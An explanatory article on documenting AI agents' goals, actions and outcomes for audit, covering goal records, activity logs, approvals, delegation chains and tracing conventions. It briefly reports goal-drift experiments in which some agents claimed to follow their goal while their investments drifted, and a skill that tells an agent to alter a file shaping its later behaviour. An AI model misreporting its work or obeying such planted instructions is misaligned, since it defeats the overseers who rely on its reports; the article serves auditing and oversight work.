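# Lifecycle Documentation of AI Agents: Recording Goals, Actions and Outcomes for Audit

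## What lifecycle documentation is and what an audit needs from it

Lifecycle documentation of an AI agent is the linked set of records of what people asked and permitted the agent to do, what it did, and what changed as a result. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling external tools, for example to query a database, edit a file, make a payment or send a message. Organisations keep these records so that someone who was not there, such as a compliance officer or a regulator, can later check what the agent did against evidence.

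*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a typical case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent followed policy, and who or what was responsible.

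These questions call for different evidence. To establish what happened, the company needs the database query, the text of the email and the address it went to. To judge whether the agent was allowed to send it, the company needs to know which policy applied that day and whether anyone gave approval beforehand. Responsibility is even harder to establish, because the employee may have given a careless instruction, the agent may have misread a careful one, or an administrator may have given the agent access to a customer database it didn't need.

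Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed agent systems could not answer such questions with confidence, because logging tools often leave out error paths, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. They base this on earlier studies of logging tools and on a security scan of six open-source projects, which they call proxy evidence. They did not audit deployed systems or examine commercial systems.

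### Runs, harnesses and records

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the moment it receives the task until it finishes or someone stops it. The software around the agent's language model, called the harness, assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the tool calls that the model requests, such as sending an email, and usually writes the log. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing from the AI developer Anthropic, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An audit also covers both, because an auditor will not find failed tool calls in the log if the harness dropped them.

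A log is a time-ordered series of entries that software writes as events occur. "Record" is the wider word, and covers any stored evidence about a run, including a copy of the agent's configuration or a manager's approval. Lifecycle documentation has three main parts:

- the goal record: what people asked the agent to do, under which limits and permissions, and in which configuration;
- the activity log: what the agent did during the run, including failed attempts;
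- the outcome record: how the run ended and what changed in the world because of it.

In the email case, the goal record would hold the employee's instruction and the agent's permissions. The activity log would hold the query, the drafts and the send command, and the outcome record would hold the delivery and the disclosure. The outcome needs its own record because an agent's closing message can misstate what happened. For the same reason, Anthropic defines a test's outcome as the final state of the environment and keeps it separate from the transcript of what the agent wrote and did.

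### From model cards to agent logs

Structured documentation for AI began with things that take no actions, such as trained models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019, proposed a standard document to accompany a trained model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections, which include model details, intended use, training and evaluation data, and caveats and recommendations. A model card helps a buyer choose between models. Because it describes a fixed artefact, it does not record what an agent built on that model later did, such as whether it emailed a customer's file.

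Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, turned to agents in use. Testing before release, they argued, misses what users and deployers do afterwards, when they connect new tools or fine-tune the model. Even two instances of the same system may have different tools and different prompts. They examined three kinds of measure:

- Agent identifiers are marks on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a request to a booking site, from which the other party can tell that an agent is involved and perhaps which one.
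- Real-time monitoring is the automated checking of activity as it happens, so that a deployer can flag or block it.
- Activity logs are records of certain inputs and outputs, which deployers and tool providers keep so that investigators can trace an incident later.

Chan and colleagues presented these as options for further study and did not call for introducing them immediately. They expected logs to be more detailed for riskier activities, since fuller logs cost more and intrude further on users' privacy.

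### The three-stage scheme

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, January 2026) organizes records by the stages every agent instance passes through: initiation, active operation, and completion or termination. This scheme is part of the transparency pillar in the paper's "Three-Pillar Model" of transparency, accountability and trustworthiness.

At the start, a human defines the scope, context and objectives of the work. For a research agent that supports a product launch, this means naming the market segments, data sources and success criteria. During operation, the software environment logs the agent's decisions, interactions and results, and the agent may consult a human when uncertain. People and authorised AI subsystems can abort or suspend a run, for instance when time runs out or the agent violates a safety rule. When it finishes, the agent should deliver its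 output with a record of the whole operation.

Cheng and colleagues require three kinds of record. State transition records mark the changes from start to finish, work progress records show the actions in detail, and human-interaction records capture every exchange with a person and every resulting decision. They call the list "not exhaustive" but consider it the minimum for acceptable transparency.

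With these records, the company in the email case could see when the run began and ended, find the query and the send command, and check whether a person approved the message. It might still not know whether the agent had permission to write to outsiders, because the January list has no entry for the terms set at initiation. The same paper shows why this matters with the example of a food-ordering agent that fails to account for a customer's allergy to wheat or soy, and the customer falls seriously ill. The customer may have worded the request ambiguously, a restaurant worker may have failed to check the order, the agent may have garbled the constraint, or the language model may have left it out of a summary. Without the customer's original words, an investigator can hardly choose between these explanations.

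*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), the October 2026 version, partly closes the gap. The environment now records the agent's objectives, constraints, permissions, configuration and governing policies at initiation. The new version also makes escalation, in which the agent passes a decision to a human, a separate state, and adds decision and escalation records to the minimum list. One sample policy requires approval for any external recipient not on a trusted list. Under that policy, the email to the outsider would have gone to a human first, and the log would show who released it. Neither version's minimum list includes a separate record of effects outside the system, such as what a recipient received.

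Both papers illustrate the scheme with an email agent and print some of its activity log. In their October paper, Cheng and colleagues say this use case is illustrative, not a production deployment or an empirical evaluation, and conclude that the framework still lacks both kinds of validation. The scheme is a reasoned proposal about what to keep, and other work has to show that it is sufficient.

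### Model, deployed agent and run

"Lifecycle" has several meanings in this literature, and a record that suits one of them may be of little use for another.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use "lifecycle" to mean the life of a model, from pretraining through adaptation, evaluation and deployment to monitoring and incident response. Their audit trail is a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the human decisions behind them. It includes events such as the start of a fine-tuning run and decisions such as approvals and waivers, with the owner, rationale and limits of each decision. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank could use the trail to establish which model version and prompt templates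 were live and who had approved the rollout. It would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received that advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail can verify the order of events but does not show that one caused another.

A deployed agent's lifecycle runs from its design to its retirement. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems in general as passing through phases "from design until decommissioning". In that time the operator may replace the agent's model, rewrite its prompts and widen its permissions while keeping its name and task the same.

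Cheng and colleagues' scheme covers the lifecycle of a single run. Nian and colleagues contrast this scope with that of Ojewale and colleagues, whose list of events includes fine-tuning and deployment but omits the tool calls, delegations, retries and fallbacks that make up an agent's conduct. The contrast is fair but not absolute, because Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail also includes metadata about individual requests to a deployed model. Other schemes do not fit fully within either scope. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) uses five stages (initialization, perception, self-action, mutual interaction and evolution), and the evolution stage, in which an agent updates its memory and improves, can extend beyond a single run.

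| Lifecycle | Span | Typical records | Use in the email case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pretraining to monitoring and incident response | Dataset versions, training runs, evaluations, release approvals | Which model the agent used and who cleared it |
| Deployed agent | Design to retirement | Prompts, tool lists, permissions, configuration changes | Whether the agent could email outsiders and who allowed it |
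| Run | Receipt of the task to finish or stop | Instruction, tool calls, approvals, results | What the agent sent, to whom and at whose request |

An audit of an agent's conduct usually needs records of both the deployed agent and the run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that a configuration shows what an agent could do, but only a run record shows what it did. In the paper's constructed teaching example, a firm's document agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor who has only the configuration can conclude that the permission was too broad, but cannot tell whether the agent ever used it. An auditor who has only the run log can see that a message left the firm, but may not learn who gave the agent that permission.

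Shared identifiers link the two. Every event in the audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues has a timestamp, an actor and fields that identify the model, dataset and deployment. If the log of each run carries the same deployment identifier, an auditor can trace the email to the run that sent it, then to the deployment, and then to the configuration in force at that hour and the person who approved it. For Zhao and colleagues, an operator's claim that the deployed agent is the documented one holds only if the run record identifies the same versions of the model, tool descriptions and controls as those in force.

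The identifier also has to distinguish individual instances, not only types of agent or models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for persistent identifiers of this kind so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical copies. Chan and colleagues had earlier proposed something similar, an "agent card" that holds the goals, tools and permissions of one instance alongside facts about the underlying system and the people involved. Without such identifiers, an auditor has to match runs to configurations by time alone, which fails during a staged rollout, when two configurations are live at once.

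### Auditability and the terms around it

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible for any violations. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct and judge what happened. It should end in a verdict on the action, its context, its compliance, the responsible party and the protection of the evidence.

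Waltersdorfer and colleagues define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material that answers concrete audit questions. Recording everything is seldom feasible, they note, so somebody has to decide what an auditor will want to know before deciding what to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both during and after a run. It assigns developers the task of building logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, and deployers the task of fitting it to their setting and protecting the logs. Where several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the trails coherent.

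Observability is an operator's view into a running system, usually through traces and dashboards. It helps engineers find faults but can leave an auditor with very little. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard may hold prompts and tool names but omit approvals, data categories, the caller's identity and any protection against later changes. In the email case, such a dashboard could show that the send command succeeded, but not whether the agent had authority to use it.

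Monitoring means watching activity so that someone or something can intervene, and it need not leave a record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging application, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy of the conversation. In 2024, they reported that some cloud providers already offered certain customers language models with no logging, subject to real-time checks for abuse. An agent run this way could be closely monitored and still be impossible to audit afterwards. A log that nobody reads until the complaint arrives may support an audit, but it cannot prevent the email that led to the complaint.

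Nian and colleagues go further and claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows largely from their definition, which requires the auditor to reach the findings from the record alone. Organisations can also assign responsibility in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends attaching accountability to roles such as the system's owner or the approving authority, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. Under such a rule, the owner of the email agent is accountable for the disclosure even if the log is lost. The company still needs the records to determine which data was disclosed, whether the agent broke policy, and what to change before the next run.

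## Recording goals, limits and authority

An agent's goal record should be complete before the run starts. If the limits exist only in a manager's memory, an auditor cannot tell whether they applied during the run.

Cheng and colleagues treat initiation as a control point, where a person can verify the agent's role, configuration and constraints before work begins. An audit needs more than the three items they list for their product-launch research agent. The table shows ten fields for such an agent, with invented values.

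| Field | Example entry for the research agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | "Recommend two customer segments for the launch of our water filter in Germany" |
| Success criteria | Two independent sources for each market estimate; report delivered by 20 March |
| Prohibitions | No contact with competitors; no findings to anyone outside the firm |
| Permissions | Search the web, read the market-data folder, send email |
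| Data sources | Two licensed databases and public company filings |
| Model and tool versions | Exact model identifier; version number of each tool description |
| System instructions | Full text of the standing instructions given to the model |
| Policy version | External communications policy, version 3 |
| Person who set the task | The product manager's signed-in account, with the time |
| Expiry | Task and permissions end on 21 March at 18:00 |

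The record should state the objective in the requester's own words, because a summary by the agent or the harness is an interpretation. Success criteria are useful only if another person could check them, which is possible for "two independent sources" but not for "a thorough report".

Permissions and prohibitions need separate fields. A permission is what the agent's accounts and tools allow, and a prohibition is what a person told the agent not to do. The research agent in the table can send email to anyone, but its instructions forbid sending findings outside the firm. If it emails findings to an outsider, it has violated its instructions. If nobody had written the prohibition, the auditor would instead question the person who left the agent's email access unrestricted.

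The permissions field should list everything the agent could access during the run, which may be far more than its stated role suggests. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. They report that enterprise agents usually run with the access rights of the employee who created them. Practitioners therefore wanted to see which permissions were active when an agent made a decision, and evidence that it had no more access than the task required. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

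The model field needs a version number as well as a product name, because a provider can change the model behind the name without announcing it. Tool descriptions also need version numbers, since the model uses them to choose tools and fill in its calls. Existing templates offer little help with recording these details. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a July 2026 draft on AI documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers only models and datasets. It has no field for an approval step or for the rules that decide whether an agent's action takes effect.

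### Identical logs, different verdicts

Suppose the research agent runs twice. Both times it downloads a price list, writes a summary and emails it to an outside consultant, with the same text at the same steps. The product manager had written "share the findings with our consultant" for the first run, but the instruction for the second was "keep the findings inside the firm". Only the second run is a violation, even though the two action logs are identical.

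An auditor who has only these logs cannot tell the runs apart, and recording the actions in more detail would not help. Nian and colleagues prove the general point for rules that a machine can check. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance is undecidable, however many events the log holds. "Undecidable" means that the surviving records are consistent with both compliance and violation.

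Many harnesses store the instruction in the same file as the actions, so the two files would differ. The auditor would still be relying on a goal record, kept inside the activity log. Some rules apply whatever the user asked. If the database licence forbids passing on price data, both runs violate it, and the auditor needs the licence to establish that.

### Instruction, interpretation, behaviour and score

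People use "the agent's goal" to mean several things. The instructed goal is the text the agent received. The interpreted goal is what the agent took that text to mean, as far as its plans and messages reveal it. The behavioural goal is the one that best explains what the agent did, and the scored goal is what an evaluator measured.

An operator can record only the instruction and the scoring rule before the run, because the agent's interpretation and its behavioural goal don't exist yet. To get closer to the interpretation, the operator can ask the agent to restate the task before it acts and store that restatement next to the original instruction. This may catch a misunderstanding early, but the agent can still act differently from what it wrote. Auditors infer the behavioural goal from the log, so it belongs in their findings, where others can dispute it, and not in the goal record.

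### When the goal changes during a run

Users often add instructions while an agent is working. In the log that Cheng and colleagues print for their email agent, a person answers an approval request with "modify" and asks to change the event date to 31 October. The harness then calls the language model again to rewrite the email. A draft with the old date was correct only until that reply.

Agents also set their own sub-goals, such as collecting competitors' prices before making a recommendation. The record should show that the agent set these sub-goals, so that nobody thinks the user requested them.

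Long-running tasks can continue after the conditions they began under have changed. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a procurement agent that manages orders and stock for days or weeks while policies, approvals and delegations change. A goal record written on the agent's first day could be out of date by its second week. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the standards process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

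An agent's memory can contain instructions that nobody gave for the current run. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and found a skill (an add-on package of instructions) that included an instruction to modify a file influencing the agent's long-term behaviour. A malicious skill could change the agent's behaviour in later sessions in the same way. The goal record should therefore identify the exact contents of the memory at the start of a run, and the log should show every later change to the memory.

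In all these cases, the operator should add an amendment and leave the earlier text in place. If the new instruction overwrites the old one, an auditor may judge earlier actions by the wrong instruction and mistake compliance for a violation, or the reverse. An amendment should state the old and new values, who made the change, when, and by what authority.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a format for recording changes to an agent's permissions. Each "authorization transition record" holds the previous permissions, the new ones, the event that triggered the change and the person or agent responsible for it. The sequence of records lets an auditor reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

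The draft's sample records show why the times matter. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, with write access listed as already in force. In another, with the same trace identifier, a user extends the permissions at 10:02 from reading the calendar to writing to it. The draft presents these as separate illustrations, but an auditor who found both in a real run would have to ask whether the agent changed the calendar two minutes before it was allowed to. If the operator had kept only the latest permissions, nobody would notice the discrepancy.

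### Experiments on goal drift

An agent's behaviour can also move away from an instruction that nobody has changed. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Technical Report* by giving four language models the job of portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The stocks fell into two groups, so investing for one goal meant neglecting the other.

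During the simulation, news articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the competing goal, but none contained an order to switch. The main score is the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share with it. If the agent invests 80% in line with the goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1. Arike and colleagues repeated each test with 20 random seeds, which varied the messages.

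All four models drifted from their goals. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more forceful prompt that called profit or emissions the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting.

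*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models and ten seeds. Over 30 steps of pressure, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations. When newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift over the next ten steps. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the correct goal.

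These results come from 2025 models in a simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents drift at work. In a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, Menon and colleagues found signs that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. The trading result still matters for record-keeping because the written goal was the same before and after the handover. To explain the second model's purchases, an auditor would need to know that another model had handled the first 30 steps and what history it passed on.

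Some apparent drift came from the wording of the goal. Menon and colleagues compared a prompt that required the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held, with one that left this out. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal under the explicit prompt but not under the vaguer one. Under an earlier, less explicit prompt, agents often wrote messages that suggested they were following the goal while their scores showed drift. The scoring was based on the assumption that agents would sell their old stocks, but the prompt did not clearly require this. An operator who writes the success criteria into the goal record before the run may notice such a mismatch.

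In another test, the researchers replaced the goal. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they edited its system prompt to ask for lower emissions, then let it continue for ten steps without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did not, and Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these two models had failed to detect the change or had detected it and not acted on it.

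The experiment did not test whether a dated notice to the model would have helped. It does illustrate the problem with overwriting prompts, because an auditor who found only the final prompt would count the first 15 steps as violations, although the agent was following the instructions it had at the time.

The record must also state whose instructions take priority. Menon and colleagues placed a user message demanding the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Following the user counts as obedience to a new instruction if the user had the authority to change the goal, and as drift if not.

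### Approvals and grants

Authority over a single action usually takes the form of an approval. In the simplest version, the agent's interface displays "Send this email?" and logs the user's confirming click. Because the agent's own software writes this entry, it is weak evidence for an outsider. It shows that the interface recorded a confirmation under someone's account. Zhao and colleagues cite a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity, which states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

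A grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues and logs, is stronger evidence because the agent does not control that server. To cover a particular action, the grant has to name the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. For a payment, these are the payee and the amount. For an email with an attachment, they include the recipient and the file's hash, a value computed from the file's contents that changes if they do.

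If the product manager approves a grant for the research agent to send its report to a consultant, and the agent then adds a page, the hash of the sent file will no longer match the one in the grant. An auditor can then see that nobody approved this version. A general grant to "send email" would not reveal the change. In the document-agent case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the verdict on one email depends on this difference between a logged click and a matching grant.

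An operator has to record these details deliberately. According to Zhao and colleagues, the IETF draft's minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient. The security organisation OWASP asks for these arguments in its guidance.

Approving each action separately gives a precise record, but a person who sees fifty similar requests in a day may stop reading them. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes. They recommend approving a limited batch instead, such as one grant listing several documents for one recipient. An auditor can still check every document against the list. Approval for "all customer emails this week" has no such list, so the agent has to decide what the person has approved. Their argument is reasonable, but Zhao and colleagues did not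 measure how carefully people read under either method.

An approval record does not show what the approver understood. A grant can show that someone using a certain account approved sending a certain file to a certain address, but the approver may never have opened the file, or may not have known that the address belonged to a journalist. Identifying the approver also requires assuming that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder, an assumption Zhao and colleagues state in their formal model. Someone who took over the account could produce a valid grant. Operators can also store the text and preview shown to the approver, which would establish what that person could have read.

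### Delegation chains

Many actions happen several steps away from the person who asked for them. For example, a user instructs an agent, which passes part of the work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool, which may contact an outside service. Under an IETF (2026) draft on agent authentication, the user is expected to delegate authority to the agent, and the audit trail is expected to record the user's context.

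Kuehlewind and Birkholz add a delegation record for each handover. It lists who delegated to whom, the scope of the permission, and constraints such as an expiry time. In their sample, an agent allows a sub-agent to send email for 29 minutes. A sub-agent should receive narrower authority than its parent, and no participant may remove or reorder the earlier names in the delegation chain.

Without such records, authority can pass to other people unnoticed. Elsayed and Jones interviewed a healthcare professional who described an employee with access to protected patient data creating an agent and sharing it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then obtain the data through the agent. A log that names only the agent and the database would make the colleague's query look authorised.

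Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record preserves these chains. For both, an auditor traces the chain from the component that carried out the action back to the person who began the task. Attribution completeness is the share of policy-relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover before the first gap.

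The following invented example has three actions by the research agent:

| Action | Actual chain | Links in the record | Recovered before the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search tool, agent, manager | All | 3 of 3 |
| Database download | Database tool, sub-agent, agent, manager | Database tool, sub-agent | 2 of 4 |
| Email to consultant | Mail tool, sub-agent, agent, manager | Mail tool, agent, manager | 1 of 4 |

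Only the web search has a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 1/3. Chain depth is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2. The email scores 1 even though the record includes the manager, because the missing sub-agent breaks the link between the mail tool and the rest of the chain above it.

A depth of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the actual chains were. A simpler system in which a person's agent always acts directly, with two links every time, would have the same depth and perfect completeness. Both measures also require someone to know the true chain, so they suit controlled tests better than investigations, where the auditor is often trying to find that chain. When several agents jointly produce a result, Nian and colleagues replace the single chain with a map of who influenced whom. Even a complete chain identifies the participants but does not establish which of them was at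 fault.

### Formats for goals and permissions

An early model for documenting changing goals came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding the results they want. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposed a document that states what a system is optimising for and the assumptions behind that choice, which designers update when the system changes. These updates resemble the dated amendment, but the report covers the design of a whole system, not what a user asked for on a particular day.

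*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposed a machine-readable file of rules for a deployed agent. A card has ten sections, including scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring and change management. Each rule in the controls section specifies an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. Exceptions need a named approver, a justification and a time limit. In a medical example, an exception for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and requires approval from two people.

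The card has a version number, and the operator stores that number with a hash of the file before deployment. Any change creates a new version that needs fresh approval. An auditor can therefore compare two versions and see which rules applied on a given date.

Mavračić's example for a bank's payment agent shows how precise the rules can be. The agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 on its own if the payee is not new, the risk score is below 0.70 and several other checks succeed. It must escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, or if a new payee would receive at least 1,000. It must refuse if the identity check has not succeeded or if there is a sanctions match.

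None of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee. The allow rule excludes new payees, and the amount is too small to trigger escalation. The three rules are only a selection, so the full card may cover this case. An operator should still state what the agent does when no rule applies, or an auditor will have nothing to judge the payment against.

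Mavračić wrote Policy Cards for banking, clinical triage and military planning, and they passed the automatic validator. This shows that the format can express rules for these fields, but not that agents follow them. A Policy Card applies to the deployed agent and has no section for an individual user's request. The goal record of a run can therefore cite the card's version and add the instruction, the requester and any narrower limits.

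Agent payment protocols document authority for a single purchase. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised. A user who is present signs the exact contents and price of the shopping cart, so the mandate covers only that purchase. A user who will be absent can sign a description of the product in advance, with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent may buy when it finds a matching offer. An auditor can check the price against the signed limit, but whether they can tell if the product was what the user meant depends on how precisely the user described it.

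## Recording actions and stated reasons

An auditor reconstructs the agent's actions from the activity log. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because a language model can respond differently to the same task and the databases and inboxes it used will have changed.

### Events and fields

Nian and colleagues limit the log to policy-relevant actions, so it doesn't need to include every computation inside the model. These actions are tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers. Which steps count depends on the deployment. Operators should also log refusals, failed attempts and aborts, because these often explain what the agent did next.

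| Event | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Tool call | Tool name and version, full arguments, result or error |
| Database query | Query text, database, records returned |
| File operation | Path, type of operation, hash of the file before and after |
| External request | Address, data sent, response |
| Refusal or block | The attempted action with its arguments, the rule, the component that refused |
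| Retry | The attempt it repeats and what changed |
| Fallback | What failed and which model or tool replaced it |
| Handover | Sender, receiver, task text, context passed on |
| Human intervention | What the person saw, their full reply, their account |
| Abort | Who or what stopped the run, why, and which actions were still in progress |

Every entry also needs a time, the identifier of the run, the component that acted and a link to what triggered the action. Nian and colleagues' formal model describes a step by its type, input, output, time and context, where context includes the approval state and the chain of callers. Their example of a poor entry is a database call logged without its query or the data it returned. An auditor who counts that call still can't tell what the agent learned from it.

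Retries and fallbacks are easily left out of logs because the run usually succeeds anyway. Suppose a payment tool times out and the agent calls it again. If the harness merges the two calls into one successful entry, a reader of the log will have no reason to check whether the payee was paid twice. When a harness falls back to a second model because the first is overloaded, an auditor who doesn't know about the switch will examine the wrong model.

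Programmers who write log statements separately for each tool will forget some. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a component that wraps the agent's functions and writes the log entries automatically. It is meant to log tool calls with their parameters, link each action to the request that triggered it, and preserve the chain of reasoning. It should write one entry before an action, one after it, and one if an error occurs. If the software crashes partway through an action, the first entry will have no later entry to match it, which shows that the agent had started the action.

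Yu's sample code is a sketch that leaves out several of these items. The entry before an action contains the time, the session and the function's name, but no arguments. The error entry sets only the function's name, the phase and the error details, and leaves the other fields at default values, so an auditor would have an error message without a reliable time or session. The sketch has no code for the entry after a successful action.

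The position of the logging component also affects which calls it records. In Yu's sample arrangement, an authorisation check and a rate limit come before the audit trail. A call refused by the authorisation check may never reach the audit trail, so the check has to write its own entry. Yu does recommend logging violations of the agent's permitted scope.

Aegis, a tool that members of Nian's group built, intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the called tool's name, full arguments and output, along with the time and the decision, and distinguishes blocked calls from pending ones. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. This suggests that recording blocked calls need not slow an agent noticeably, although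 the figures come from Aegis's own developers.

### Traces, spans and identifiers

Most software that records agent activity organises it into traces and spans. A span describes one operation, such as a model call or a database query, including its name and its start and end times. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. Each span has an identifier, and every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. These parent identifiers link the spans into a tree.

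OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and fields for such data so that different tools can read it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the calls to the language model. Under these conventions, a simple run of the customer-email agent could look like this:

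- invoke agent: customer-email agent
  - chat: language model plans the task
  - execute tool: query customer records
  - chat: language model drafts the email
  - execute tool: send email

The tree shows that the agent made both tool calls and in what order. Both calls have the agent as their parent and neither is linked to the other, so the tree does not show whether the email contained data from the query. Nian and colleagues point out that, with traces in general, an auditor has to infer what each step relied on. Comparing the query's result with the email's text would help, if the spans contain both.

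One trace often covers only one request, so a user who sends three messages to an agent may create three traces. A correlation identifier, which OpenTelemetry calls `gen_ai.conversation.id`, connects them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends that recording software fill in the identifier when it is "readily available", for example because the framework manages the conversation history. Developers who manage the history themselves can choose whether to add it. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining such data, requires the identifier on every span in a conversation and asks for a unique name for each agent.

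The AI events recorded by Drupal, a project that develops software for managing websites, lack the shared field. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, the events contain everything needed to reconstruct a conversation between a user, an agent and its sub-agents, but a reader has to pick the identifiers out of a free-form list of tags by looking for prefixes such as `ai_agents_caller_runner_`. An auditor who does not know the prefixes could easily conclude that the sub-agent's calls had no parent.

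The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry marks them as "Development", and in June 2026 the project moved them into their own repository. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. A search for the old name would miss newer spans. Version 1.41 added the workflow span and split agent invocation into two types.

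OpenTelemetry also tells software that uses version 1.36 or earlier of its convention not to switch to a newer version by default. This avoids breaking existing dashboards, but two parts of one agent system can then write logs in different formats. Operators should store the convention's version with the log, or an auditor may mistake a renamed field for a missing one.

The standard names do not cover everything an audit needs. Honeycomb lists nine types of operation, including chat, tool execution, retrieval and agent invocation, but none represents an approval, a policy block or an abort. An operator who adopts the conventions still has to define entries for these events and link them to the spans they affected.

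### The log of an email agent

Cheng and colleagues print a log of 14 entries for their group-email agent, with the newest first. The table lists the entries in chronological order. Its last column shows information missing from the printed text, some of which the system may store elsewhere.

| No. | Entry, paraphrased | What an auditor learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System receives a "generate-send" call | A request started the run | Caller, instruction, recipients |
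| 2 | Agent becomes active | The run left its initial state | Configuration in force |
| 3 | System calls the language model | Drafting began | Prompt |
| 4 | Model gpt-oss:20b finishes the email | Which model wrote the draft | Text of the draft |
| 5 | Review component receives a call from the agent | The run reached a review step | Identifier of the agent instance |
| 6 | Component reads the review settings | The initiator must approve once the email exists | Who chose this rule, and when |
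| 7 | A language model finds the condition met | Its reason, and a time for the draft of 08:24:37 | Which model made the judgement |
| 8 | Component identifies the reviewer | The initiator's email address | Evidence of that person's authority |
| 9 | Component selects "approval" | What kind of reply it wanted | The options it offered |
| 10 | Component selects a channel | Where it sent the request | Confirmation of delivery |
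| 11 | Component creates a work item | An identifier for the request | Link to the exact draft |
| 12 | Review process finishes and waits for a reply | The system paused for a person | How long it waited |
| 13 | Reply arrives: "modify", with a new event date | The reviewer wanted a change | The replier's account, and the rest of the instruction |
| 14 | System calls the language model again | A second draft began | New prompt and result |

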